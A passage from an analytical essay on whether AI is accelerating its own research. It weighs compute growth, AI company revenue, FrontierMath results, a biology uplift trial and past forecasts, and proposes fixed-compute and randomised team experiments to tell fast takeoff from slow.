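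However, a steady line doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI, because the resources behind it haven't been steady. The world's supply of AI computing power grew about 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or nearly fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Suppose a laboratory's research inputs also grow fivefold a year, and its models gain 15 points a year. Each point then takes about 11% more input than the last. If the inputs grew only threefold, the models would gain about 10 points a year without additional help from AI labour. If they still gained 15, AI's added contribution would be equivalent to multiplying all the other inputs by 1.7.

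The same figures can support the sceptics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress has cost more. If spending stopped growing, progress would slow unless AI made up the difference.

Averaging scores across skills can also hide a change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models did better on programming tests than their overall score suggested and worse in mathematics. Programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, and it could improve faster than other skills for a while without moving the overall index much.

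### Why a year of data cannot decide

Even perfect measurements would leave the question open for some time. Suppose AI already did all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software efficiency took six months to double for the first time. With $r=1.2$, progress accelerates and the first three doublings take about 16 months. With $r=0.8$, it slows down, and they take about 22. The next table uses the conversion from the work of Cunningham's group, about 4.5 points on the Epoch index for each doubling of efficiency:

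| Time since the start | Doublings with $r=1.2$ | Doublings with $r=0.8$ | Difference on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1 point |
| 24 months | 5.0 | 3.3 | 8 points |
| 36 months | 9.2 | 4.4 | 22 points |

After a year, the software is 4.4 times as efficient in the first case and 3.6 times in the second. Published estimates of yearly improvement in algorithms range from 1.5 to 10 times, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. After three years, the software is nearly 600 times as efficient in the first case and about 20 times in the second, so the difference is obvious, but much of the time to prepare has passed.

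A larger $r$ would show up sooner. With $r=2$, the same software would be about six times as efficient after a year. So the steady reading of the public index is better evidence against a very strong loop that has already started than against a weak one that is only beginning.

### World output

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles over one year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which would double output in roughly 23 years.

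World output is a poor guide to what comes next, because even very fast growth in AI revenue would barely show up in it for two years. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion, for a total of roughly $100 billion. World output is about $120 trillion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing eightfold a year, it would equal 0.7% of today's world output after one year, 5% after two and more than 40% after three. We shouldn't expect growth to continue at that rate, because customers would run out of money to spend.

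Revenue itself is a more sensitive indicator. Suppose someone who expects a sudden takeoff has no idea how large the AI industry will be when it happens, and thinks the takeoff is equally likely to come during each of the six tenfold steps in annual revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion. They would see only a one-in-three chance of revenue reaching $100 billion, four steps up, without a takeoff. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy gradually would think this almost certain, so reaching $100 billion without a takeoff favours the gradual view by about three to one.

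A believer in a fast takeoff can object that their view doesn't imply this prediction. If the takeoff comes from a kind of AI nobody has invented yet, sales of today's language models have no bearing on it. The objection is fair, but it weakens as those models do more of the research, because the new kind of AI would then appear in a world that language models had already changed.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

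On the limited-scope account, AI should improve fastest where a computer can check its answers, and much more slowly elsewhere. Mathematics fits the first half of this prediction. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that take experts hours or days, with answers that a program can verify. The best systems solved about 10% of them at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch corrected the collection between the two results and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the correction can't explain such a large rise.

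AI systems have since moved from test problems to famous open ones. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Lean can check a proof far too long for a person to referee, and Claude could keep trying until the proof passed.

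The best evidence for laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to do biology experiments with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

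The 97.6% score on FrontierMath and the 5.2% result in the trial don't show that AI is better at mathematics than at laboratory work, because they come from different times and measure different things. The trial used models from mid-2025, when the best Tier 4 score was also about 5%, and AI progressed rapidly in the more than a year between the two results. FrontierMath tests what an AI system can do alone, while the trial tests how much it helps a beginner who still has to handle the equipment. A novice with perfect advice might still fail because of an unsteady hand or a contaminated sample, and an expert might have benefited more.

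A fair comparison would repeat the trial with current models and include experienced scientists. If AI still made no difference, that would support the accounts in which its scope or effect is limited. A large improvement would suggest that laboratory work was only lagging behind.

People disagree about which of the two fields AI research resembles. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is surprisingly like the mathematics that AI now does well, because much of it involves searching persistently for easy improvements. That describes speeding up existing code better than it describes choosing what to try in the next large training run.

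### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, at least at first. In early 2026, its creators graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as forecast. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's data suggests that the gap has since widened for real research tasks. But Mowshowitz calculates that METR's doubling of the pace came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Both can be true, because an AI system can speed up research as an assistant long before it can do whole projects alone.

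People who expected a small effect did worse at predicting the speed of research. According to Mowshowitz, the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The top of Greenblatt's range is at the bottom of the range METR now considers plausible. These were careful estimates by people who had criticised exaggerated claims, so the error should make sceptics cautious about assuming no acceleration by default.

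Some predictions can be checked soon. Anthropic has forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027. In a reply, Redwood Research said it expected this forecast to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It predicted instead that AI would by then make research engineering about twice as fast and would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. By METR's account, the predicted speedup may already have happened. It is much less clear that AI has reached that success rate on day-long tasks, since OpenAI's staff still often have to help it with shorter ones.

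### Two better tests

Measuring progress at a fixed amount of compute would remove the largest source of confusion. Every three months, a laboratory could train the best model it can with the same number of operations and publish the score. Any improvement would come from better algorithms or data. If each advance speeds up the next, the time for each doubling of efficiency should shrink, for instance from 6 months to 5.3 and then 4.8. If returns diminish too quickly, it should grow, for instance from 6 months to 7.1 and then 8.5. The laboratory would also have to report its staff and its compute for experiments, because hiring more people would shorten the doublings too. The training run would have to be fairly large, because some of the best algorithms help only at scale.

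*AI #196* reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Unlike a benchmark, it has no set of questions that models can eventually finish answering. But perplexity also falls when a company uses more compute, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods unless OpenAI also publishes the compute it used.

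The other test is to randomly assign research teams to work with or without AI, and give them all equal compute for experiments. METR's 2025 trial did this for single programming tasks. A version for research would let each team work for several months. Judges who don't know which teams used AI would then measure how much each team's results improve a standard model.

The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect. Research results vary widely, so suppose that a typical team's result differs from the average by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. Detecting a doubling with 80% reliability would then take about 33 teams in each group, which a large laboratory could manage over a year or two. Detecting a 20% gain would take about 470 teams in each group.

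A company in a race has little reason to take AI away from half of its researchers. It could instead give one group the latest model and the other the model from a year before, which would slow its research less and be more useful for judging takeoff. The loop depends on each generation of AI speeding up research more than the last one did. If the latest model makes teams 1.5 times as productive as its predecessor did, and the predecessor made them only 1.2 times as productive as the model before it, AI's contribution is growing. The fixed-compute series would show whether that growth is enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the research. If teams gained more from each new model but doublings still took longer, the limited-effect account would be right for AI research itself. If teams gained only on tasks with automatic scoring, the evidence would point to limited scope.
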